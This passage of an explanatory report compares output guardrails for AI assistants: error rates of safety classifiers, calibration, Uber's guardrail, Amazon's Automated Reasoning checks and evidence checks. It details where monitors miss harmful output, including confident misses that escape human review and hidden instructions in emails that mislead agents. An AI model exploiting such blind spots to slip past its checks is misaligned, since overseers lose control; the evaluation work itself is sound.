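For Llama-3.1-8B the best temperature was about 9, which turns a confidence of 99% into about 62%. The correction reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 across the six general models. It changed no verdicts, because a score above 50% stays above 50%, and it kept the items in the same order of confidence. A developer who had set the threshold at 90% would see fewer flags and need to choose a new threshold. Hu fitted the temperature on half of the items and tested it on the other half, but both halves came from the same seven sets, so the result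 doesn't show that the correction would hold on unfamiliar text.

Which cases go to a human reviewer depends on how they rank by confidence, and temperature scaling cannot improve that ranking. The next table gives the general model's error rate on the items it still decides alone, after a reviewer has taken the ones it is least confident about.

| Model | Decides everything | Decides 80% | Decides 50% |
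|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

Qwen2.5-32B makes 136 mistakes per 1,000 items when it classifies every item. If the 200 items it is least confident about go to a reviewer instead, about 58 mistakes remain among the other 800, so that fifth of the items contained more than half of the mistakes. For OLMo-2-7B, the least confident fifth contained only about 28% of the mistakes. Many of its mistakes were harmful items that it labeled safe with high confidence, so they would not be sent to a reviewer.

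Hu summarises the same property for the dedicated filters by averaging the error rate over every possible division of the work. WildGuard scored 0.069, Aegis 0.083, Llama Guard 3 0.094 and ShieldGemma 0.174, against 0.140 for the average general model. All of this assumes that someone is available to read the held items. At a service with 10,000 drafts a day, holding a fifth of them would leave 2,000 drafts a day waiting for a reviewer.

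### Answers are harder to judge than prompts

Wu and colleagues scored prompts and answers separately. They began with 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 57% of them unsafe. Two small reasoning models, which write out intermediate working (a "reasoning trace") before they answer, responded to the prompts. Altered versions of both models that no longer tended to refuse also responded, to ensure there were enough harmful answers to test. This produced 5,000 sets of prompt, trace and final response.

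Three larger models labelled each part, and their majority vote set the label. People reviewed a label only when no model in the majority had supported it with an exact quotation from the text. Each of the 18 filters then judged the prompt alone, the prompt with the trace, and the prompt with the response.

The main results use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of harmful items caught):

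$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

| Filter | Prompts | Reasoning traces | Final responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 57.9 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| Mean of 18 filters | 75.8 | 66.3 | 70.5 |

Fourteen of the 18 filters scored highest on prompts, lower on final responses, and lowest on traces. WildGuard scored more than 16 points lower on responses than on prompts, so a developer who chose it as an output guardrail based on its prompt results would get worse performance than expected.

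The scores are also worse than they look, because a score in the sixties is poor on this test. About 45% of the final responses were unsafe, so a filter that flagged every response would get an F1 score of 62. ShieldGemma scored below that, and Llama Guard 3 scored only four points above it. The comparison is a little unfair, since F1 gives no credit for passing harmless text and nobody would deploy a filter that flags everything.

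YuFeng-XGuard, a filter from 2026, performed best on final responses in this test, clearly better than the older filters. It wrongly flagged 14.8% of harmless responses and missed 10.6% of harmful ones. If these rates held and one draft in a hundred were harmful, only about 6% of the drafts it flagged would be harmful.

Scores on reasoning traces matter when a product shows users the model's reasoning. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the model includes harmful details in its trace, then refuses to give them in its final response. A guardrail that reads only the response would correctly pass it, but users would already have seen the details in the trace.

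Wu and colleagues also tested whether filters could point to the passage that justified a verdict, which a system would need to revise a draft instead of blocking it. Only four of the 18 filters write explanations. The best of them, YuFeng-XGuard 8B, scored 13.7 out of 100 for overlap between its explanations and the labelled passages in final responses. The measure may account for part of that low score, because an explanation in the filter's own words can identify the right passage while sharing few words with it. But Wu and colleagues also found explanations that failed to identify the problem.

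### Rules the filters were not built for

Companies often want to enforce their own rules as well as general ones. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 filters on rules from eight domains, including finance, law, education and social media. They extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents and had lightly restricted models write texts that broke each rule. They then used another prompt to make each text's purpose harmless with as few changes as possible. The safe text keeps most of the alarming words, so the two versions are hard to tell apart by vocabulary.

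Miss rates for five of the filters, calculated from the published recall, were as follows.

| Filter | Messaging and posting platforms | Finance | Law | Writing code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51% | 51% | 51% | 93% | 30% |
| WildGuard | 15% | 23% | 36% | 50% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70% | 99% | 99% | 77% | 48% |
| Aegis (stricter version) | 29% | 39% | 64% | 44% | 19% |
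| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 18% | 14% | 26% | 45% | 10% |

ShieldGemma missed 99% of the finance violations, but its four categories do not cover financial misconduct. The miss rate therefore reflects the difference between Google's policy and the test's policy more than the model's quality, though it is still the figure that matters to a bank. Microsoft's commercial service, Azure Content Safety, had a recall of zero in finance, so a bank that relied on it to enforce the test's finance rules would have had practically no protection.

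Kang and colleagues conclude that filters tend to tolerate misses in order to avoid false alarms. On social media the average precision was 0.701 and the average recall 0.479. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, those averages imply a miss rate of 52% and a false alarm rate of roughly 20%. Both are high, so these filters were not especially careful about harmless text either. The same arithmetic gives WildGuard a false alarm rate of about 39% on texts for messaging and posting platforms such as Instagram and X, three times its rate in Hu's comparison. (These are estimates, because the published scores may be averages over many categories of harm.)

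Kang and colleagues take their Llama Guard 3 results as evidence that a larger filter is not always better, but this looks doubtful. The smallest version, with one billion parameters, had a higher average F1 than the version with eight billion (0.485 against 0.423). However, its recall was between 44% and 53% in every domain, and its finance scores imply that it flagged about 45% of the unsafe texts and about 46% of the safe ones. Random guessing would do as well, so the result mainly shows how badly the larger model did on these rules.

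Of the 14 filters that scored high enough to compare, most did better when they had context. In the code-writing domain, 12 did better on conversations than on single statements or instructions, and in cybersecurity 13 did. This suggests that an output guardrail should receive the user's question along with the draft.

### Other reasons why the rates differ

Some errors in these tests are disagreements about the labels. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items without seeing the original labels, then measured agreement using kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Overall agreement with the original labels was high, at 0.89 and 0.87. On the Aegis items it was only 0.68 and 0.61, although the two models agreed with each other at 0.91. A filter that agreed with the two models where they differed from the original labels would be marked wrong.

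Acceptable and unacceptable text can differ only slightly. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a filter that applies whatever policy the developer supplies, flagged a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice, though the labellers had called it safe. GOV.UK Chat has to make a similar distinction between explaining tax rules and giving tax advice.

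Wu and colleagues' labels may also favour certain filters. One of the three labelling models belongs to Alibaba's Qwen family, and so do the base models of the highest-scoring filters. Related models may classify harmful content in similar ways, though the study was not designed to test this.

Benchmark items also vary in difficulty. XSTest includes safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a process. Qwen2.5-32B missed none of the unsafe prompts in that set but flagged 28% of the safe ones. On ToxiChat, its false-alarm and miss rates were both 6%. It did worst on BeaverTails, the set closest to an output guardrail's job, with a false-alarm rate of 30% and a miss rate of 18%.

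A filter may also have an advantage if its developers trained it on examples similar to those in the test. WildGuard and Aegis, the two filters with the lowest miss rates in Hu's comparison, were trained on data that overlaps with the test sets named after them. Those miss rates are averages over six sets, so a rate 30 points too low on one set would lower the average by only 5 points. WildGuard also did comparatively well on POLY-GUARD's newly written texts, so overlap is unlikely to explain most of its result. Wu and colleagues took all their unsafe prompts from S-Eval, and one of the filters they tested, Alibaba's Octopus, had been trained on it.

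ShieldGemma's results are the hardest to reconcile. In Hu's comparison, it rarely raised false alarms but missed half of the harmful items. Wu and colleagues found far more false alarms than misses, but in POLY-GUARD it missed most violations. The teams may have worded the policy differently or converted the model's output into verdicts differently. Hu's experiment with the letters A and B shows that such a change can determine whether a model mostly misses harmful items or mostly raises false alarms, but we can only guess whether this happened with ShieldGemma.

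Newer filters' results also vary widely between tests. *CorrectGuard*, a Microsoft study (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), ran three of them on 13 public datasets. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B had an F1 of 88 on Wu and colleagues' prompts, but on these datasets it missed 46% of the texts it should have flagged, with a false alarm rate of 7%. Gpt-oss-safeguard missed 49%, with a false alarm rate of 6%, and Granite Guardian 3.1 2B missed 59%, with a false alarm rate of 10%. Several of the datasets contain instructions hidden in documents or emails to mislead an agent. A filter trained mainly to recognise harmful content might well pass such an instruction, because the wording can be polite.

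### Error rates on live traffic

A filter's error rate on a benchmark predicts its error rate on live traffic only if the traffic resembles the benchmark. Real users ask about different subjects in different words, and most of them have no harmful purpose. Users who try to get around a filter can raise its miss rate well above the figures given here.

Measuring error rates in live use is difficult because someone has to decide which verdicts were wrong. Faulkner and colleagues point out that privacy rules or contracts may forbid the operator's staff from reading what users wrote. The operator can then see how often a filter flags something, but not how often it should.

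Faulkner and colleagues propose a second model that estimates whether each verdict is correct. They trained it on labelled public data and tested it on one dataset at a time, each left out of its training. With GPT-5.4 as the second model, the best version correctly judged 84% of Granite Guardian's verdicts, only 58% of which were right. But a verdict has two possible values, so identifying a wrong verdict also identifies the right one. In effect, the method runs a larger and better filter behind the smaller one. The same version improved on Qwen3Guard in only 6 of the 13 datasets. In a version for services where even a machine may not read the text, the second model received only a scrambled numerical representation of it, and the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 3.1.

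Pal and colleagues, who built and run Uber's guardrail, report a false alarm rate below 1% and a miss rate below 2% across various agents in live traffic. For production samples without known labels, a stronger model that does not see the guardrail's decision judges whether the interaction was permitted. A separate review then settles the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree. Pal and colleagues warn against using the share of blocked messages as an error rate, since a guardrail that blocks 2% of replies could be right about all of those blocks or none of them.

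On Uber's own benchmark, the best version of its guardrail wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate messages and wrongly approved 4.7% of illegitimate ones. Error rates in live use are lower, perhaps because the benchmark includes many deliberately difficult cases. These rates are not comparable with those for Llama Guard or WildGuard, which check for harm in general. Uber's guardrail checks whether an agent is keeping to a narrow job, which is easier to define, using a list of permitted requests and replies written for that agent.

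Uber's claim about misses is also harder to verify than its other claim. If 1% of replies are unacceptable, a random sample of 5,000 contains about 50 of them, and a miss rate of 2% would mean about one miss. Reviewers find misses faster if they start with the replies on which the two models disagree, but they will find an unacceptable reply that both models accept only if it falls in the sample of agreements. Pal and colleagues state both rates as upper limits and don't report how many interactions the rates are based on.

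## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks: testing answers against written rules

A language model makes the final judgement in Uber's guardrail and all the safety filters above. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks use a logical solver instead. AWS made the checks generally available in August 2025 as part of Bedrock Guardrails. They suit questions that written rules can settle, such as who qualifies for a refund, a loan or parental leave.

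### From a staff handbook to a verdict

The customer first uploads a document of rules, such as a staff handbook. A language model extracts the rules and a list of variables, which are the facts that the rules depend on. One rule in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, part of the product manual, grants parental leave to full-time employees with more than 12 months' service:

$$(\text{isFullTime} \land \text{tenureMonths} > 12) \Rightarrow \text{eligibleForParentalLeave}$$

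The arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right side". Each variable also has an English description that guides the translating models, for example in converting "2 years" to 24 months. AWS calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, describes the extraction in more detail. It is a later version of a 2025 preprint by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues. The software splits the document into passages, has a model translate each one into formulas, and merges variables that appear to mean the same thing. If a formula contains an error such as bad syntax, the software sends it back to the model for repair. Subject experts can then read the rules in structured English and try them on test questions, but this review is optional.

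Several language models separately translate the question and the draft answer into the policy's variables. Suppose an employee writes, "I'm full-time and I've been here for 18 months. Can I take parental leave?" and the draft answer is "Yes, you are eligible." The question supplies two premises, isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and the answer supplies one claim, eligibleForParentalLeave = true.

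The models may not agree on the translation, so the software gives each pair of premises *P* and claim *C* a confidence score:

$$\text{confidence}(P, C) = \frac{\text{number of translations that imply } P \Rightarrow C \text{ and do not rule out } P}{\text{number of translations}}$$

An and colleagues used three models and required all three to agree, which they describe as the default. With three models, the score can only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so thresholds of 0.7 and 0.95 would have the same effect.

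The solver then checks whether the rules and premises contradict each other, because any claim can be proved from a contradiction. If they don't, it checks whether they imply the claim, its negation, or neither.

### Seven results and what to do with them

The check returns one of seven results for each claim it finds. AWS recommends an action for each result, and the last column of the table maps these actions to the five decisions.

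| Result | When it occurs | AWS's recommended action | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID | The claim follows from the rules and premises | Release the answer, log the proof, and look for untranslated parts | Pass |
| INVALID | The opposite of the claim follows | Withhold the answer; rewrite it with the help of the contradicted rules, or block it | Revise or block |
| SATISFIABLE | Neither the claim nor its opposite follows | Add the missing condition, ask the user about it, or add a caveat | Revise or clarify |
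| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises or the rules contain a contradiction | Look for the contradiction in the input, then in the policy | Clarify if the user's facts conflict; otherwise block until someone repairs the rules |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | Too few translations agree | Improve the variable descriptions, ask the user, or adjust the threshold | Clarify |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The input exceeds the processing limits | Break the input into pieces or simplify the policy | Verify in smaller pieces |
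| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the text matches no variable | Add variables, or use another check to filter off-topic text | Verify by another check, or block |

Adding a caveat counts as revision. For the last four results, AWS mainly advises fixing the policy or the input, which helps with future questions, often without specifying what to do with the current draft.

The check does not enforce any of these decisions. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, it operates in "detect mode only", so an INVALID answer still reaches the user unless the customer writes code to stop it.

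Each claim in an answer gets its own result, and the overall result is the worst of these. AWS ranks TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS as worse than INVALID, so an application that handles only the overall result might ask the user to clarify one claim without addressing another that the solver had refuted.

### The parental-leave rule on four drafts

The results below follow from An and colleagues' definitions, if the models translate each draft correctly and the policy contains only the parental-leave rule.

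| Facts in the question | Draft answer | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | "Yes, you are eligible" | VALID | The rule applies, so eligibility follows |
| Full-time, 18 months | "No, you are not eligible" | INVALID | The rule proves the opposite |
| 18 months, hours not stated | "Yes, you are eligible" | SATISFIABLE | Eligibility follows only if the employee is full-time |
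| Full-time, 6 months | "Yes, you are eligible" | SATISFIABLE | The rule does not apply, so it neither proves nor refutes eligibility |

When the hours are missing, the assistant can ask, "Do you work full-time?" or change the answer to "Yes, if you work full-time."

The result for six months is more surprising, because most readers would take the rule to exclude this employee. The formula gives only a sufficient condition for eligibility and leaves everyone else's eligibility open. The solver therefore cannot refute "yes" or confirm the correct answer, "no", so either draft would come out as SATISFIABLE.

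For a SATISFIABLE result, the service returns one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false, which a developer can compare to find the missing condition. In the six-month case, the two scenarios differ only in whether the employee is eligible, so the application has nothing useful to ask her. An application that responded to every SATISFIABLE result with a caveat would release a wrong "yes" in this case.

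A very similar example in AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives a different result. There, the policy grants leave to employees with at least a year of service, the draft promises it after 3 months, and AWS gives the result as INVALID. That is correct only if the policy also contains the reverse rule:

$$\text{eligibleForParentalLeave} \Rightarrow (\text{isFullTime} \land \text{tenureMonths} > 12)$$

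With both rules in place, "yes" at six months becomes INVALID and "no" becomes VALID. AWS generally advises customers to write most rules in if-then form, and those who do may not notice that the reverse rule is missing. The reverse rule can also be wrong. If another page of the handbook grants leave to part-time staff after two years, the reverse rule would make the solver reject correct answers to those employees.

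### A case with interacting rules

A solver is unnecessary for a single rule about parental leave but becomes more useful when several rules interact. An and colleagues' main example is a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can also buy credits at $0.60 each, in batches of five, and use them at $1 each for up to half of the admission, but anyone who uses credits gets at most a 25% discount. A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

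A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the draft says that she does not have enough. The obvious calculation supports the draft:

$$(37.50 \times 0.60 + 10) \times 1.10 = 35.75$$

However, if she buys 15 credits for $9, the admission comes to $37.50 × 0.75 + $10 = $38.125. The credits cover $15 of this, and she pays the remaining $23.125 in cash. With tax, she spends

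$$(9 + 23.125) \times 1.10 = 35.3375,$$

which is just within her budget. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both considered credits when asked to judge the draft, but dismissed them because they reduce the discount, and both accepted the "no". The solver found the combination that makes a visit possible.

The check returned SATISFIABLE, not INVALID, because the formulas leave open whether she buys credits. But the visitor asked whether she could visit, and there is a way to do it, so for her the answer is wrong. A SATISFIABLE draft can therefore be misleading as well as incomplete. The developers chose this example, and both Claude models are from 2025, so it shows what a solver can add but not how often a solver would outperform a current model.

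### What a VALID result covers

According to AWS's *Prove it part 2*, an article for startups, automated reasoning "never asserts something it cannot prove". This is true of the formulas, but a VALID result on a sentence also depends on how accurately the sentence was translated into formulas.

Requiring several models to agree removes some translation errors, but the models can all mistranslate a sentence in the same way. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) tested how well small models translate short logic problems into formulas. Most of the team works at AWS, but they did not test the service itself. Their best model's first attempt was equivalent to the reference formula for 44% of problems. In a separate comparison, the same model generated ten translations of each problem. Choosing one from the largest group of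 equivalent translations was correct 25.9% of the time, compared with 24.1% for choosing at random.

That is weak evidence about AWS's service, which uses different models and withholds a verdict when they disagree. But it shows that the most common translation can still often be wrong.

A correct translation may also be incomplete. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy allows late work with a doctor's note and has no variable for whether the note is genuine, the claim may be judged VALID. The service can list "fake doctor's note" as a premise it could not translate. AWS writes on one page that the phrase "will likely" appear in that list, but on another only that the checks may be able to point out such statements "in some cases". An application should check the list of untranslated parts before it releases a VALID answer,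 though even an empty list does not prove that the translation was complete.

The solver also treats the user's facts as true. If an employee claims 18 months' service but her personnel record shows only three, the check still returns VALID for "Yes, you are eligible". To prevent this, the application would have to fetch the record and include its contents in the check's input.

The extracted rules may also misstate the document. AWS suggests describing tenureMonths as the number of complete months worked, so someone who has worked for 12 months and three weeks has a value of 12. The formula requires a value greater than 12, so it doesn't apply to her even though she has worked for more than 12 months.

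An and colleagues found a more serious case in Ryanair's refund policy. Near the beginning, the policy rules out a refund if the flight operated and the passenger did not travel. Later it lists exceptions, including passengers who were denied boarding. The software turned both passages into unconditional rules, so a passenger denied boarding was both eligible and ineligible. When a draft answer correctly stated that such a passenger could get a refund, the check returned IMPOSSIBLE. The error was in the formulas, and the result helped the reviewer find it.

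AWS generates a "fidelity report" for each new policy, which scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it, and links each rule to the sentences it came from. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose another test in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* and tried it on two Texas legal codes. A model translates a formula back into English and then into logic again, and a solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they differ, there is an error somewhere. A match is evidence that the original translation is correct, but not proof, because a misreading in the first formula can carry through both later translations.

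*interwhen* (2026) describes a system that goes further by proving that its checking code matches a formal specification. But a language model writes that specification from the policy, so the proof doesn't cover the translation from English to logic, where the Ryanair error occurred.

### What the developers measured

An and colleagues tested the check on ConditionalQA, a public set of questions whose answers hold only under stated conditions. They used 391 questions and answers about 59 documents and created wrong answers by removing conditions, reversing claims or combining contradictory ones. This produced 377 valid examples and 186 that were not valid. They ran the check three times on each of the 563 examples, for 1,689 decisions, using rules that nobody had reviewed.

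Their main measure is soundness, defined as

$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong answers approved}}{\text{all decisions}} = 1 - \frac{10}{1{,}689} = 99.4\%.$$

In this evaluation, a wrongly approved answer counts as a "false positive" because VALID is the positive result, but it is a miss in the terms used for the other guardrails. The check approved 10 of 558 wrong answers, a miss rate of 1.8%. It confirmed only 169 of 1,131 valid answers (14.9%), so its false alarm rate was 85.1% if every result other than VALID counts as a flag.

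| Method | Soundness | Wrong answers approved | Valid answers confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, all three translations agree | 99.4% | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| The same, two of three agree | 99.2% | 2.5% | 16.9% |
| The same, one translation | 98.4% | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| Language model as judge, all three calls agree | 98.2% | 5.4% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended reasoning | 97.1% | 8.8% | 55.0% |
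| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several sampled answers | 93.0% | 21.1% | 86.3% |
| LINC, an earlier system that also uses a solver | 99.9% | 0.2% | 6.6% |

Only AWS's check and LINC exceeded 99% soundness, and LINC could not formalise 696 of the 1,689 examples. With a single translation, AWS's check performed about as well as the three-call judge, so most of its advantage came from requiring the translations to agree. That requirement cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169.

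Soundness overstates this advantage, because a check that approves very few answers will rarely approve a wrong one. AWS's three-translation check approved valid answers at about 8 times the rate at which it approved wrong ones, compared with about 6 times for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning. An approval from AWS's check was therefore somewhat stronger evidence that an answer was valid, but Claude approved nearly four times as many valid answers.

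Like accuracy, soundness depends on the base rate. If only 0.5% of drafts were wrong, a check that approved every draft would score 99.5%. An and colleagues acknowledge that their soundness measure rewards withholding approval, and they also report the share of valid answers that the check confirmed. They chose soundness because customers who run large chatbots wanted to know how likely the check was to wrongly approve any given request.

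If 500 of 10,000 drafts were wrong, the mix used earlier for the online shop, the check would approve about 1,420 correct answers and 9 wrong ones at the measured rates. It would hold the other 8,570 or so, about 94% of which would be correct. An and colleagues argue that a held answer is a deferral, not a failure, because the system can revise it or send it to staff. In their test on six companies' policies, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that the check itself rated VALID from 9% to 46%. A bank with staff to read the held answers might accept this, but a small shop would still need someone to handle about six in seven answers.

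The claim of more than 99% soundness also rests on few examples. Each example ran three times, so the 10 wrong approvals could come from as few as four of the 186 wrong answers. With so few examples, the true miss rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 5%, and a rate above about 3% would put soundness on this test below 99%.

The main result also doesn't measure whether the check returned the right kind of objection. It counts a wrong answer as caught if the check returned anything other than VALID, such as INVALID or SATISFIABLE. A developer who plans to block INVALID drafts and ask users about SATISFIABLE ones would need to know how often the check returns one of these results when the other is correct.

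An and colleagues acknowledge that answers altered by a fixed procedure may not resemble the mistakes that language models make. Their Ryanair study is closer to real use, with 62 examples that were taken from the policy or written by a language model or people. Before anyone reviewed the rules, the check approved 11 of 44 valid answers and 2 of 18 wrong ones. After several hours of human work on the rules, it approved 20 of the valid answers and none of the wrong ones.

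This suggests that reviewing the rules improves both rates, but zero errors in 18 cases is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 15%. Only about a third of the examples were held out from the review, so the rest could have influenced the corrections. Larger policies would also take more work to review, since one 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

The current version takes 5 to 15 seconds on average to validate an answer because it calls three models. A check like this could more than double the wait for a reply from GOV.UK Chat. The current version also cannot check an answer that is still streaming.

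### The advertised accuracy and the missing independent test

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), the launch announcement, promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In the developers' paper, the check detected 14.9% of correct responses, and its accuracy in the usual sense was 42.4%. The paper's figure above 99% is for soundness, which measures how rarely the check approves something wrong. AWS may have based its claim on another test, perhaps with reviewed rules, but the announcement doesn't describe one. A customer could easily take the claim to mean that the check recognises nearly every correct answer, which the published results contradict.

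There appears to be no published independent test of the service, and outsiders cannot repeat An and colleagues' test exactly because their altered version of ConditionalQA is not public.

*VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2025), a paper by AWS staff, reports that an agent answered 94.7% of a set of financial questions correctly when its instructions included rules generated by Automated Reasoning checks. The same agent scored 4.3 percentage points lower without the rules. This shows that formal rules can be useful as instructions, but no solver checked the agent's answers, so the result does not measure how often Automated Reasoning checks err.

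### Two other ways to turn a policy into code

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a system that checks only tool calls, so it does not have to translate each answer. One model writes rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source language for access permissions. Ordinary software rejects rules with errors or contradictions, and a second model judges whether the remaining rules match the original text. A tool call already has named fields, such as a patient and a dose, so the system can apply the rules without a language model, and only the policy can be mistranslated. Cedar cannot assess a reply in plain English, so it could not check the parental-leave answers.

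Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of a medical-records agent through their rules. With the benchmark's standard tools, the rules blocked all 89 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record. A system that blocked every change would get the same score, so this result shows that the rules were strict but not that they were accurate. The two rules that blocked the most calls required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before any change. The recorded tasks probably gave the agent no chance to get confirmation, in which case these two rules would account for most of the result. The main results don't include a false alarm rate, though Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off protections that are too restrictive.

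*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) keeps language models in the check but asks them narrower questions. For example, if a policy requires a handover once a customer has asked for a person twice, a small model answers "Does the customer ask for a person here?" with yes or no for each message, and ordinary code counts the yes answers. A stronger model helps build this program in advance, and other models generate cases where it might depart from the policy. Mazza and Levi report that SCOPE had the highest average accuracy on four policy tasks among the methods they compared, and that its verdicts changed much less between repeated runs than those of large reasoning models. SCOPE gives up formal guarantees to handle policies that a solver cannot.

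AWS's formulas cannot express "for every message in this conversation". An and colleagues accept this limit because policies written for people rarely need complex statements of that kind, but Mazza and Levi argue that real policies commonly require counting or repeating a check. Both could be right about the policies they have in mind, since rules on refunds and parental leave mostly concern the facts of one case, while rules on how an assistant should behave often depend on the whole conversation.

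## Checking claims against sources before an answer is released

Amazon's solver can test only the claims that its rules and variables cover. Most of what an assistant tells people comes from ordinary documents such as help pages, guidelines and contracts, and nobody will turn all of those into formulas. An evidence check, usually done by a language model, compares a draft directly with such documents.

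### From a draft to a list of labelled claims

Suppose the online shop's assistant drafts this answer: "You can return the kettle within 30 days. Return postage is free, and it has a two-year guarantee." According to the returns page, customers have 30 days and must pay the return postage. The page has no information about guarantees.

The check begins by splitting the draft into claims to judge one at a time. Each claim has to make sense alone, so "it" might become "the kettle". The claim also has to keep its conditions. If a draft allows returns "within 30 days if the box is unopened" and the split drops the last part, the check will judge a claim that the assistant never made. Isolating claims is difficult for models. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, a model asked to subtly alter a source passage could not reliably isolate the claim the citation was meant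 to support.

Some claims should be left out of the check. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, split answers about heart disease into claims about the guideline and claims about the patient, because no guideline can confirm a particular patient's age. For each guideline claim, their software fetched the five passages closest to it in meaning.

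Next, the judge labels each claim. *SAGE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a system that answers questions about ancient Chinese documents, uses four labels: supported, contradicted, insufficient and not applicable. The claims in the kettle draft receive three of these labels.

| Claim | Passage found | Label | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer can return the kettle within 30 days | "Returns accepted within 30 days" | Supported | Keep it |
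| Return postage is free | "Customers pay return postage" | Contradicted | Revise it |
| The kettle has a two-year guarantee | None | Insufficient | Search again, or remove it |

The hardest judgment is whether the evidence contradicts a claim or is insufficient because it doesn't mention it. In *LLMpedia* (2026), human experts disagreed with a model judge most over this distinction, though they agreed with 87.9% to 93.9% of its "supported" and "insufficient" verdicts. A guardrail that rewrites contradicted claims and searches again when evidence is insufficient would therefore sometimes take the wrong step.

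*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that uses code to compare exact claims, such as a stored sum of money, with the source. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate model call, which receives only the claim and the cited passage, so the reasoning that led to the claim cannot affect the result.

A passage can also support a claim that is accurate but about the wrong subject. *PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of finding how old the US president's wife was when the Camp David Accords were signed. An agent that wrongly picks Ronald Reagan instead of Jimmy Carter can find accurate passages about Reagan's wife and calculate her age correctly. The paper's verifier therefore checks whether the evidence supports the answer to the specific question and rules out the plausible alternatives.

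Finally, the system combines the labels into a decision. SAGE uses fixed rules to do this. It finishes if the main claims have enough support, searches again if evidence is missing and the budget allows, and otherwise abstains. These outcomes correspond to passing, verifying and blocking. A stricter rule fails the whole answer if any sentence lacks support.

### BeliefRAG: when to search again and when to give up

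*BeliefRAG* (Pu, September 2026) focuses on what to do when the evidence is not yet good enough, a decision that SAGE's rules treat briefly. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches documents and gives the results to a model to answer from. BeliefRAG judges the retrieved passages as a whole instead of labeling single claims. Pu explains that low confidence can come from a missing fact, disagreement between passages or weak evidence, and that each calls for a different response.

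The system has six actions.

| Action | What the system does | Closest of the five decisions |
|---|---|---|
| RETRIEVE | Searches and adds up to five passages | Verify |
| REWRITE | Changes the search query | Verify |
| VERIFY | Removes passages that a model judged unhelpful | Verify |
| ANSWER | Answers because the question now looks answerable | Pass |
| STOP | Ends the search and gives the best answer available | Pass |
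| ABSTAIN | Gives no answer | Block |

At each step, a model reads the evidence and gives it four scores between 0 and 1: how far it supports a complete answer, how much of the required information is missing, how seriously the passages conflict, and how uncertain a careful reader would remain. Ordinary code adds measures of relevance, novelty and cost. Fixed rules then work through these questions in order:

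1. Is a correction already under way? If so, finish it.
2. Is the conflict score at least 0.50, or reliability below 0.30? If so, remove the bad passages, rewrite the query and search for replacements.
3. Is answerability at least 0.50, with acceptable conflict? If so, answer.
4. Does another search have at least a 10% chance of making the question answerable, and does budget remain? If so, search.
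5. Did the last search add little that was new (novelty below 0.20)? If so, rewrite the query before searching.
6. If none of these applies, stop, or abstain if the evidence is inadequate.

The system corrects its set of passages before answering because the set can look complete but contain contradictions. Replacing bad passages matters more than finding them. On questions that require several linked facts, the full procedure was 68% accurate, compared with 63% when the system removed weak passages without searching for new ones.

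### What the 0.50 threshold measures

Answerability is a predicted probability that the model would answer correctly if it answered now. Pu fitted it on 300 training questions:

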